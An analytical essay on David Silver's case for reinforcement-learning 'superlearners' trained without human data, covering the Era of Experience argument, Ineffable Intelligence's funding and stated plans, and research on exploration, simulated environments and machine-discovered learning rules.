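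Their point about changing goals matters more for a general learner. An agent that has only ever received one number as its reward cannot separate the contribution of speed from that of safety, so it has to learn again from new rewards if its owner's priorities change. An agent that receives separate scores can learn about all of them at once and switch its behaviour almost immediately.

Animals seem to work more like this. They have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and their brains assign more value to food when they are hungry. Vamplew and colleagues explain that the brain chemical dopamine mainly marks the difference between expected and received reward, like the correction in temporal-difference learning, rather than serving as a universal reward signal. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with many drives. The critics accept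 that an artificial agent with a single reward might likewise develop several internal goals, but they think it is more practical to design these in.

Vamplew's team criticises the form and safety of the reward, which does not undermine learning by trial and error. They agree that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and simple language. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains even knowledge, learning and imitation. If Vamplew's team is right, a superlearner should receive several rewards instead of one, but it could still learn without human data.

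### Three eras of AI

LLMs became the dominant form of AI soon afterwards, although pre-training involves no reward at all. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released in April 2025, Silver and Sutton explain this with a history in three eras. In the era of simulation, RL agents mastered games and other tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward. These agents discovered new strategies, but each agent was good at only a narrow range of tasks. The era of human data, which began with OpenAI's GPT-3 according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, produced LLMs that could do a huge variety of tasks. But in Silver and Sutton's view, AI lost the ability to discover its own knowledge. They expect an era of experience to combine this ability with the breadth of LLMs.

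Their argument has five premises:

1. The human data that could still improve a strong system is running out.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in human data, so a system cannot get them by imitation.
3. An agent that acts in an environment keeps producing new data, and this data improves as the agent does.
4. RL can turn such data into superhuman ability, as it did in games.
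5. The real world provides enough measurable rewards to do the same outside games.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 paper by Silver and Richard Sutton, concludes that agents learning mainly from experience will surpass people in many fields, and that data from experience will eventually far exceed human data. Its main example of an agent producing its own data is AlphaProof. According to the paper, AlphaProof started with around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

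### What the new agents would be like

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from LLMs in four ways. First, the agents would learn from long streams of experience. In the LLM systems they describe, little or no information carries over from one conversation to the next, and the model optimizes only for the current one. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could instead track the user's sleep, activity and diet for months and learn which advice works. It could also accept short-term drawbacks for a long-term benefit, as people do when they study a language.

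The agents would also have a wider range of actions and observations. Besides holding conversations, they would run programs, operate computers through the same screens people use, and work with physical equipment such as telescopes or a laboratory's robotic arm.

The agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from measurements in the environment and not from a person's prior judgement. If an expert reads a cake recipe and gives it a high score, Silver and Sutton call that score human prejudgement. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it tastes good, the reward is grounded even though it comes from a person, because it reflects the consequences of the action.

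Finally, the agents could learn their own ways of planning and reasoning, perhaps using lists of numbers instead of words. LLMs often work through a problem in written language before answering, but Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for this. An agent could also use a world model to predict the effects of its actions, such as how joining a gym would affect a user's heart rate, and correct the model whenever a prediction turned out wrong.

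### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton write that most high-quality data sources have been used up or soon will be, and that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for how much data exists or how fast developers are using it, and cite no measurement of the slowdown.

Their claim covers only sources "that can actually improve a strong agent's performance". A better learning method could learn more from the same text, so the number of sources that meet this condition depends partly on the method. People also keep producing new text, although probably not fast enough for developers to keep multiplying the size of their training sets. Human data will plausibly limit pre-training at some point, but the essay does not establish when.

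Knowing exactly when human text will run out would not settle whether LLMs have a future. A shortage of text limits how much a model can learn by imitation, but the model can then learn through RL, which produces its own data. The shortage is a good reason to add experience to human data, but not to discard the human data developers already have.

### Does human data impose a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton therefore depend more on their claim about what human data contains. They write that imitation alone has not achieved superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and probably cannot. This is reasonable, but a system that imitates many people can still outperform each of them. Suppose 11 experts each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. A majority vote would then be right about 92 percent of the time. A network trained on their answers and set to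 give the most likely one would behave much like that vote.

Voting fails when the experts share a misconception, which is the kind of error Silver and Sutton have in mind. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an agent that cannot do so would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. This history is good evidence that progress needs experiments, but not that an agent should start without human knowledge, because the scientists who replaced Newton's mechanics had first learned it from other people.

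Human ratings can impose another limit. If people reward only the answers they already consider good, an agent cannot learn a better strategy that they fail to appreciate. The limit may still be well above what the raters can do themselves, because it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to find one. For example, someone may be able to follow a proof they could never have invented.

Neither ceiling applies to a system that starts from human data and then learns from grounded rewards, as AlphaGo and AlphaProof did. Silver used AlphaGo and AlphaZero to explain his vision in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), released the same month as the essay. According to the episode's description, both systems surpassed people through RL without prior human knowledge, but this is true only of AlphaZero.

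In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel makes a similar point by comparing human data to fossil fuels, which will not last forever but which societies needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He expects systems will eventually learn better without any human starting point. Until then, he argues, human data gives a model a reasonable first guess, so it succeeds often enough for RL to work.

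Sutton rejects this in Patel's interview. He argues that a first guess has to be a guess about something, and that predicting text gives a model no goal that would make one answer right and another wrong. But RL with a verifiable reward supplies such a goal, and it can test and correct what the model learned from text. When Patel brought up LLMs that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a proof only requires working out the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world responds. His objection is therefore weaker where a computer can check the answer, but it remains open for problems that require learning how the physical world behaves.

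### From games to problems without a score

Those are also the problems for which Silver's game results provide the least evidence. Silver and Sutton admit that the earlier RL agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many unclear goals. But they think rewards are plentiful because the world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, exam results, crop yields, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

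A quantity can be measurable without being a useful reward. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million finished games in three days. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded by an exam at the end of a three-month course would need about 15 months to collect as many results, even with a million students at a time. Weekly tests would give earlier feedback, but the tutor would still have to work out whether a student improved because of its lessons or because of a holiday in Spain. Exam results also only approximate how well someone speaks Spanish, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

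The argument applies best to fields where results are quick and cheap to obtain and closely reflect what people want. Programming often meets these conditions, as does the search for stronger materials if a simulator predicts their strength accurately. The argument applies least well to fields like drug development, where Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs would still need slow real-world trials. They suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

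### How much human data the essay allows

Ineffable Intelligence has a stricter aim than the essay. The Decoder quotes Silver as saying that the company wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver and Sutton wrote only that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience. They note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They would let an agent use an LLM's computations to choose actions while planning. They also suggest that users could adjust the agent's reward by stating their goals and giving feedback, so that a small amount of human data would guide a large amount of autonomous learning. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that this would be enough to make such agents safe.

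The essay's evidence that the new era will come soon also depends on human data. Silver and Sutton cite three agents that operate computers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two systems that solve difficult reasoning problems, AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. All five began with a network pre-trained on human data, so they are good evidence that RL can extend what a model learned from people, but they are not examples of learning from nothing.

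Silver's case for a superlearner therefore also depends on the premise that starting from human data does more harm than good in the long run. Silver and Sutton write that human data reduced the need for exploration. They regard this as a loss because RL researchers neglected methods that could discover radically new behaviour, but needing less exploration is also the main benefit of starting from human data.

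Silver has become more confident about the transition since the essay. He called it "inevitable" in the abstract of a talk in Cambridge that November, *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), citing AlphaZero, AlphaProof and DiscoRL, a system that discovered RL algorithms better than any that people had designed. He also has a reason unrelated to performance for avoiding human data. He told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World, 2025). Someone interested in that question could want a superlearner even if a system that starts from human text would reach superhuman ability sooner.

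## 2026: what Silver says Ineffable Intelligence is building

Silver now runs a company devoted to that question, Ineffable Intelligence, which dates from November 2025. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) reported his departure from Google DeepMind the following January. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) notes that it had no established commercial product at the time. The investors include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed and Index Ventures, and the British state's Sovereign AI. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin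 (2026) points out that the six senior people who joined in September with the title of cofounder did not found the company.

### The stated aim

Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*, a short profile on the investor's website, describes a superlearner that would work out everything for itself, from basic motor skills to "profound intellectual breakthroughs". It is supposed to keep doing this endlessly, without relying on human data. Some people, including Josephine Kant of Sovereign AI, write "super learner" as two words.

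AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, so a single system with this range would be a large step beyond it. Motor skills and intellectual breakthroughs also happen on very different timescales. A simulated robot that adjusts its joints 20 times a second takes 1,200 steps in a minute. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward one minute away is worth only about 0.000006 times an immediate one. That may be fine for learning to balance, but an agent with this setting would have no reason to spend a day on a proof. γ would have to be about 0.9999996 for a reward a day away to keep half its value, and each value estimate would then depend on more than a million future steps. A designer could reduce the problem by also letting the agent choose actions that last minutes or hours, such as "try to prove this lemma". Sequoia mentions no such mechanism in its profile and promises only "the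 world's most powerful reinforcement learning algorithms".

In April, Silver told WIRED for *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that Ineffable Intelligence's mission is "making first contact with superintelligence", by which he means a system that discovers "new forms of science or technology or government or economics" for itself. He calls the project his life's work, and Exame reports that he will give any money he makes from it to charities.

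Government and economics differ from the other items in his list. Experiments can test a theory or a machine regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but whether a form of government works depends on the people who live under it. An agent that had learned nothing about people could at most find a form of government that suits the other agents in its simulation. To find one that suits humans, it would need experience of humans or a simulation that reproduces their behavior, which people would have to build from human data.

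### Fossil fuel and a flat Earth

In the same interview, Silver compared human data to fossil fuel, as Patel also does. The comparison suits his argument because fossil fuel is convenient but will run out, while an agent can keep producing experience for as long as it acts. But training on a text does not use it up, so a developer can train the next model on the same text. Only text that has not yet been used for training becomes scarce. Someone who accepts the comparison could therefore still start every new system from human data.

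Silver's second argument was a thought experiment about an LLM trained at a time when everyone believed the Earth was flat. If it could learn only from what people wrote, it would repeat their mistake, because getting better at predicting their text would not correct it. An agent that could take its own measurements might find the mistake. For example, it could measure the Sun's angle at noon in two places 800 kilometres apart on a north–south line. The angles differ by about 7 degrees, which would not happen on a flat Earth under a distant Sun.

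The thought experiment is a good argument for letting a system test its beliefs against the world, but a weaker one for Silver's own plan, because he told WIRED that Ineffable Intelligence's agents would learn in simulations. If people who believed in a flat Earth had written the simulation, every measurement the agent took would confirm that belief. Physics simulators for robots commonly use a flat floor and constant gravity, because the Earth's curvature makes no difference over a few metres. An agent could train in such a simulator forever without discovering that the Earth is round.

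A simulation can still teach an agent things the simulation's builders did not know. The people who programmed the rules of Go could not have told AlphaGo Zero which moves were best, and it found variations that were new to professionals. An agent can discover consequences of a simulation's rules, but it cannot discover that the rules are wrong. This limitation matters little in mathematics, where theorems are consequences of assumptions, but an agent looking for new physics would also need data from real experiments.

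### A lab for reinforcement learning alone

Silver also told WIRED that he wanted a lab devoted only to RL. The large AI companies mainly use RL to improve LLMs. A team there that wanted to start from random behaviour would have to compete for chips with teams whose methods improve the company's products now.

Other researchers who left or avoided the large companies give similar reasons. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, thinks heavily commercialized companies can no longer do this kind of fundamental research. Javed, Sutton's cofounder at Oak Lab, argues that the leading labs are stuck because a new approach makes results worse before it makes them better. AlphaGo Zero's network was at first weaker than one trained to imitate people, but it caught up in less than a day. Nobody knows how long a system that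 has to learn everything would lag, and a lab that sells LLMs has little reason to wait.

### How the investors describe the plan

Three of the company's investors have published accounts of it. They have a financial interest in its success, and their accounts differ in ways that matter for the technical plan.

Huang and Lin's essay for Sequoia sets the strictest limits on method: "No pre-training. No imitation." This excludes the first stage of AlphaGo, AlphaStar and AlphaProof, but a superlearner might still talk to people or read books once it had learned enough to do so. Whether that would count as relying on human data depends on the definition. The definition matters because an agent that reads a library after a year of training without text would get most of the knowledge that an LLM starts with.

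Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes a system that generates knowledge through interaction with "engineering environments". If this means environments for engineering tasks, such as designing a circuit or a bridge, the plan is narrower than Sequoia's "world built to teach it" and closer to existing work. The agent could receive a verifiable reward from software that calculates whether the bridge holds. The phrase could also mean environments that engineers have built, in which case it adds no detail about the plan.

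Silver's teams removed human data where they could and brought it back when exploration became too hard. A separate Lightspeed essay instead presents his career as the steady removal of human knowledge, from Atari through Go and MuZero to AlphaProof. That is true up to MuZero, but AlphaStar and AlphaProof both learned from human data before their RL began.

Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026) is more candid about what the firm bought. It describes the investment as in some ways "the ultimate people bet", on someone pursuing a goal "that can’t even be fully described". Huang likewise told WIRED that the company stood out for Silver's track record and the purity of his vision. These are sensible reasons to back a researcher, but they make the $1.1 billion evidence of confidence in Silver and only weak evidence that anyone has seen the method work.

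### The October interview

Silver gave a fuller account on 13 October 2026, in an episode of Sequoia's podcast, *David Silver and Lasse Espeholt of Ineffable Intelligence* (2026). Espeholt is one of the September cofounders. Huang, whose firm has invested in the company, hosted the hour-long conversation, which also covered objections to the plan.

According to Sequoia Capital's summary, which is more specific than the April statements about the agent's starting point, the agent would begin knowing nothing and discover science, mathematics and language for itself. Language is the most surprising of the three because so much of it is convention. Simulated agents that earn reward by finding food together might well develop a signal for "food on the left". But no amount of such experience would teach them that the English word is "food", since that depends only on what English speakers say.

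A superlearner could pick up some human conventions without human examples. For instance, it could in principle learn the proof language Lean by trial and error, because the software rejects every line that breaks its rules. English has no such checker, so people who wanted to use the superlearner's discoveries would have to teach it a human language or learn to decode its own. The phrase "first contact" fits this situation because it usually refers to a meeting with beings who share no language with us.

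In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that human language was probably not the most efficient medium for thought. According to the summary, Silver also made a stronger claim in October, that reasoning in human language is a ceiling and not a foundation. An inefficient medium would only slow a system down, whereas a ceiling would stop it however long it reasoned. Any such ceiling must be quite high, because LLMs were already making discoveries by then. One chapter of the episode compares LLMs with superlearners.

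The episode introduces "crucibles", apparently the company's name for its training environments. The chapter titles give some idea of how Silver and Espeholt think about them. One begins "Don't breadcrumb the objective" and then mentions simple rewards and emergent complexity. Breadcrumbs are presumably small rewards along the way. Omitting them would fit the 2021 "reward is enough" hypothesis but make exploration harder.

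Another chapter title describes Go as boring with one agent and infinite with two. A lone agent soon has nothing left to learn. With two, each agent's improvement gives the other a new problem, so no designer has to think up harder tasks. Competition and cooperation among many agents in a crucible might supply new problems in the same way. AlphaStar showed the weakness of this idea, because even its large league of agents needed human games to find good strategies.

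Silver and Espeholt also discussed an objection from Sutton. According to Sequoia's summary of an August interview, Sutton and Javed hold a "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it after leaving the simulator. Sutton and Silver agree about learning from experience but differ on where the experience should come from. Silver wants to do much of the early work in simulation, including research on how superintelligences could coexist, before anything affects the real world.

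### The forecast

In the October interview, Silver also said he expects strong evidence for the approach within a year (by October 2027) and superintelligence within three (by October 2029).

His own record shows how ambitious this is. His teams at DeepMind took more than three and a half years to get from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 to MuZero in November 2019. That was very fast progress, and it produced an algorithm that could learn board games and Atari games, with a separate network for each game. The new company has better chips and can build on later RL research. But it has given itself less time, and it has to solve problems that MuZero did not face, such as building the environments and transferring skills between them.

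The first date is more useful than the second because it comes soon and concerns evidence. But Sequoia does not explain in its summary what would count as strong evidence. If an agent learned a complicated new game from scratch, Silver's supporters might call it a success, while sceptics could reply that AlphaZero did much the same in 2017.

### What the computing and the staff suggest

An RL company has to pay for computing power to generate its data during training, whereas an LLM developer already has the text when pre-training starts. Computers must run the simulation and the agent's network at every step, then train the network on the results. AlphaZero, for example, used far more chips to play games than to learn from them. The Google Cloud deal gives Ineffable Intelligence access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which combine general-purpose processors (Vera) with graphics chips (Rubin).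 This combination suits RL because many simulators run on general-purpose processors, while neural networks run best on graphics chips.

Espeholt has worked on this division of labour for years, and Sequoia's summary traces the company's approach to two of his systems. In IMPALA, from 2018, many programs called actors each run a copy of the environment and the policy. They send their experience to a central learner, which improves the policy and sends it back. The actors' copies of the policy are always slightly out of date, so the learner adjusts the weight it gives their experience. It divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and caps the result, usually at 1. If the probability was 0.5 under the old policy and is 0.2 under the new one, the ratio is 0.4, and the experience gets 40 percent of its normal weight. If the new probability were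 0.8, the ratio would be 1.6, and the learner would cut it to 1 to keep rare events from causing huge corrections.

SEED RL, from 2019, moved the policy from the actors to the central machine. The actors only run the environment and send every observation to that machine, which chooses actions for thousands of them at once. This adds a short delay to each step, but the company no longer has to copy a large network to every actor, and the expensive chips stay busy. SEED RL could train on millions of video frames per second. Both systems process experience more efficiently, but they don't make an agent better at exploring, so they would help a superlearner only if it can find rewards.

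Kahn names the other five recruits as Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh, Alexandre Laterre, Chris Apps and Heather Gorham. The group came from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture capital firm Flying Fish. The researchers' earlier work gives some clues to what they may do now:

- Czarnecki, Oh and Apps worked on AlphaStar with Silver, which suggests an interest in training large populations of agents. They also know at first hand how badly AlphaStar did without human data.
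- Czarnecki later helped to train agents in a huge variety of automatically generated 3D games. The company may want to generate its crucibles in a similar way, because people could never design enough of them by hand.
- Oh was the first author of the paper on DiscoRL. In that project, agents learned with an update rule that was itself a neural network, and an outer training process adjusted the rule so that the agents earned more reward. A superlearner might use a learned rule of this kind in place of the temporal-difference rule.
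- Laterre worked at InstaDeep on Jumanji, a collection of puzzles and planning problems that run on the same chips as the agent's network, which makes them very fast.

These are guesses, since people often change subject when they change jobs. But they fit together fairly well, and none of the four lines of work depends on a language model.

The team is small. One chapter of the October episode covers 20 people and the computing power per person. If the company has 20 employees, the April round comes to $55 million per employee, so most of the money is probably meant for chips.

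### What remains undisclosed

WIRED found Silver cagey about the simulations in April. Sequoia's summary of the October interview gives them a name but doesn't describe them, and the investors' profiles contain no technical specification.

| Part of the plan | Description so far | What outsiders would need to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | RL from a blank start, without pre-training or imitation | The type of network, the learning rule and the method for keeping old skills |
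| Environments | Simulations called crucibles | The rules of at least one crucible, and how it relates to the real world |
| Rewards | Apparently simple, without rewards for intermediate steps | The exact reward in one environment, and how often an untrained agent earns it |
| Results | A forecast of strong evidence within a year | A skill the agent learned from nothing, with the experience and computing it took |
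| Timetable | Superintelligence within three years | Milestones before then that the company could miss |

How often an untrained agent earns the reward is the easiest of these facts to measure and one of the most informative. If agents in a crucible regularly earn some reward before training, the company can probably improve them with existing methods. If they almost never do, it will need a much better exploration method than AlphaStar's, and faster chips alone are unlikely to be enough.

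## What a superlearner would need: simulated worlds, exploration and continual learning

Faster chips let an agent make more attempts, but the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 12 correct steps in a row and each step offers 10 options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10¹² attempts. A computer that simulates a million attempts per second would need about 12 days to make that many. If the task has 20 steps, the same computer would need about 3 million years. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle tasks only three steps longer in the same time.

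### Stepping stones

Now suppose the agent receives a reward for each correct step and retains what it has learned. It finds each step after about ten attempts, so all 12 take about 120. Its memory doesn't have to be perfect. If it repeats each known step correctly 90 percent of the time, it still needs only about 230 attempts. The rewards can also be further apart:

| Steps between rewards | Average attempts needed |
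|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 2 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion |

The video game Minecraft contains a task of this kind. To obtain a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. DreamerV3, a program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, was the first to find diamonds without a curriculum or recordings of human players. But it received one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and people who knew the game had listed those steps. Silver and Espeholt advise against "breadcrumbing" the objective, so they apparently want to avoid such lists, which nobody could write for an unsolved scientific problem anyway.

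Alternatively, the designer of the 12-step task could use a curriculum, starting the agent one step before the end, where it succeeds after about ten attempts, then two steps before the end, and so on. This again takes about 120 attempts, even though the only reward is at the end. But the designer has to know what the situation looks like one step before success, which is rarely possible with an unsolved problem.

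A curriculum can also consist of separate tasks, which software selects by difficulty. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always fails. An agent that always fails has no successful attempts to compare with its failures, so it learns nothing from the reward.

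A curiosity reward is a bonus the agent gets for reaching situations that are new to it. One formula adds 1/√n to the reward on the nth visit to a state, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a large environment, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, the bonus can instead depend on how badly a network predicts some feature of what the agent sees. Researchers often test such methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. MuZero scored zero on it, despite its success on other Atari games. OpenAI researchers reported in 2018 that an agent with a prediction-error bonus averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,700 for human testers.

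A curious agent that is rewarded for surprise may get stuck watching a television that shows random noise, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Seeking novelty also works poorly when there are too many new things to try. A chemist could spend a lifetime mixing untried combinations of substances without learning anything useful.

Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, since a copy of the agent is always about as strong as the agent. But it can run out of useful feedback. In a 2024 interview with the podcast TalkRL, Silver said that AlphaZero kept improving in some games and seemed to level off in others, and he attributed the difference to draws. Go, as AlphaZero played it, always has a winner, while most very high-level chess games end in a draw. If 95 out of 100 games are drawn, only five contain any information about which side played better. Silver thought there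 were reasonable ways around this. A harder limitation is that self-play needs a contest between opponents, and problems such as designing a vaccine don't have one.

Ineffable Intelligence may also be tracking how far its agents get. In Sequoia Capital's chapter list for the October interview, one title includes the phrase "human-journey milestones". This could mean steps in human history, such as making tools or learning to count. The company could measure progress against these milestones without rewarding agents for reaching them, which would be compatible with avoiding breadcrumbs.

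### XLand and its successor

DeepMind has built environments that combine self-play with an automatic curriculum. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues introduced XLand, a 3D world in which software can generate an enormous number of games. Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, now oversees Ineffable Intelligence's science team, according to Kahn.

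Each task in XLand combines a landscape, a set of goals and the other players. Players can pick up and carry the cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in the landscape, which come in three colours. Goals consist of simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", combined using "and", "or" and "not". A player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. A player earns a reward of 1 at each step on which its goal is met and 0 otherwise. Since software can check any such goal, nobody has to design a reward for each new game.

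The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes. The last generation of agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, each a different combination of landscape, game and co-players, and every agent took 200 billion steps. A two-minute game has 900 steps, so each agent played for the equivalent of more than 800 years.

Training on a fixed selection of tasks failed, so Stooke and colleagues had software choose tasks based on the agents' current performance. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which first learned from the policy of the one before. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, though this is easier than playing well. These tasks included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had not encountered in training. In unfamiliar situations, the agent often tried things out until it recognised that it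 had reached its goal.

Earlier training also made new tasks easier to learn. After 100 million more steps on a single new task, which took about half an hour of computing, the agent often did far better than before. An agent that started from scratch often failed completely on the same task because it lacked the skill to earn any reward, which the trained agent had gained from earlier games.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next version, which could produce over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. It added rules for how objects change. For example, placing a yellow sphere next to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, often didn't know these rules and had to discover them by experiment. A wrong combination could destroy an object the agent needed, leaving it stuck until its next attempt.

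AdA had several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and could remember its earlier attempts. Its network weights stayed fixed after training, so it held what it learned about a new task only in its memory, which worked much like the text an LLM can refer to during a conversation. The team found this memory mattered a great deal, since a plain recurrent network, an older design that carries forward a summary of the past, could not adapt to these tasks.

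The team selected training tasks in two ways. One method compared AdA with a policy that did nothing, and dropped tasks that seemed to offer AdA little to learn. The other estimated how far AdA fell short of the best possible result and kept an archive of the tasks with the largest gaps. A smaller trained network also guided AdA during its first 4 billion steps. That network had learned from scratch by RL, so the training used no human play.

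AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players on 30 new tasks written by people. This is good evidence that an agent can learn how to investigate unfamiliar situations without human examples. However, all 10⁴⁰ tasks use the same few shapes, colours, relations and rules for combining objects, so they are less varied than their number suggests. For a superlearner, the number of tasks matters less than whether new tasks keep requiring new ideas.

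### Worlds that a model generates

Since 2025, developers have had another way to produce environments. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced that August, turns a written description into a world that a person or agent can move through at 24 frames per second. A neural network trained on video generates each new image from the previous images and the user's actions, so nobody has to program the landscape or its physics. At its release, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for a few minutes and had difficulty with several independent agents in the same world.

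Both limits matter for a superlearner. An agent cannot learn to carry out a week-long project in a world that lasts for minutes, and worlds with many agents are central to what Silver and Espeholt describe. The world's rules also need to stay the same. If a wall occasionally vanishes when the agent looks away, the agent may learn to look away from walls to get past them.

Two versions of Hafner's program learned such a simulator from different data, and each approach had a drawback. DreamerV3 learned its world model from its own play, so it needed no human recordings but had to practise in Minecraft itself. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then trained inside that model and obtained diamonds without ever practising in the real game, though only in a small share of attempts.

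A simulator trained on human video still depends on human data. People chose what to film, and the video shows them walking, driving and cooking. An agent could learn to imitate that behaviour from simulated people without seeing the original video. But Silver's objection to human text applies only partly to video. A book written when people believed the Earth was flat would repeat that belief, but a film of a falling stone shows how stones fall, whatever the camera operator believes.

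A hand-programmed simulator contains no recordings, so training in it would satisfy the "no imitation" rule in Huang and Lin's account. But it does contain human knowledge, because someone has decided which objects exist and how they interact, and it takes a lot of work to build. Prime Intellect, a company that provides environments for training LLMs, called building environments "the new data labeling" in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. The company has an interest in this view, but the comparison is fair, since developers may have to pay people to build environments even if they stop paying them to write answers.

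In October, Silver and Espeholt discussed how to keep human bias out of the crucibles. They cannot remove every human choice, since even a random world generator has a designer, but they can choose rules that don't prescribe the solutions. The rules of Go, for example, are a human invention but don't specify how to play well.

### Could language or science arise in a simulator?

Agents that see different things and share a reward have a reason to communicate. Many experiments have produced such communication, but it often has little in common with human language. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues had pairs of agents talk about objects with different colours, shapes and styles. With a large vocabulary, the agents tended to use a separate symbol for each object instead of combining a word for the colour with a word for the shape.

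Giving each of XLand's 12 combinations of colour and shape its own symbol would take 12 symbols instead of 7, only five more. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the agents would need 10,000 symbols instead of 200. Kottur's agents began to combine symbols when the researchers restricted their vocabulary and memory. So a language with some kind of grammar could plausibly arise in a simulated world, but only if that world makes simpler codes inadequate. The ability to discuss things that are absent, hypothetical or abstract would need further pressures, and nobody knows which ones are enough.

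AdA's search for hidden rules already resembles simple experimental chemistry, and an agent could become very good at such searches without knowing any real chemistry. A simulator doesn't have to contain the true laws of nature to teach an agent how to look for laws. This is probably the best argument for training a future scientist in simulation, though the agent would still need real experiments to learn the facts about nature.

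Silver told TalkRL that DeepMind originally treated protein folding as an RL problem, in which each folding movement was an action and a well-folded protein earned a reward. He said one of his biggest contributions to AlphaFold was encouraging the team to drop that approach. AlphaFold instead learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. Silver considers designing new proteins much better suited to RL, because it involves choosing among possible designs. A superlearner that avoided human data would need a way to measure protein structures itself, or it would have to count the results of human experiments as part of its own experience.

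### Learning rules discovered by machine

To benefit from better environments, an agent also needs a good way to learn from them. People devised temporal-difference learning and the other standard rules over decades, and researchers have since tried to automate this work. According to the history in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Houthooft and colleagues trained a program in 2018 to find a useful error measure for RL agents. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues let a program discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The program found its own alternative to value estimates, and the rule it learned from toy problems alone also worked to some extent on Atari games.

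Junhyuk Oh, who according to Kahn now runs RL at Ineffable Intelligence, led the successor project, DiscoRL, with Silver and others. In the inner of its two loops, an agent plays a game and outputs a policy, a conventional value estimate and two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the rule, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the policy and the two unlabelled lists. The agent then adjusts these outputs towards their targets and learns its value estimate by a conventional method. Because the rule network sets the targets for the unlabelled numbers, it determines what they come to represent.

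The outer loop improves the rule. It measures how much reward agents earn after several updates and calculates how a small change in the rule would have affected that reward. As a simplified example, suppose the rule has only one adjustable number, a step size η, and an agent's estimate is 0 when it should be 1. After one update the estimate is η, so the squared error is (1 − η)². With η at 0.1, the error is 0.81. The outer loop calculates that a larger η would have reduced the error, so it might raise η to 0.2, which lowers the error to 0.64. DiscoRL does the same with a whole network of adjustable numbers and uses the reward of many agents instead of squared error.

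The best-known rule, Disco57, came from agents playing 57 Atari games. Its average score over the middle half of results was 13.86, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. This was higher than the score of any earlier rule, including MuZero's. Disco57 also beat all published methods on 16 games from another collection, ProcGen, which were not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered with 103 environments, did about as well on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. This result is encouraging for a company that plans to build many different environments.

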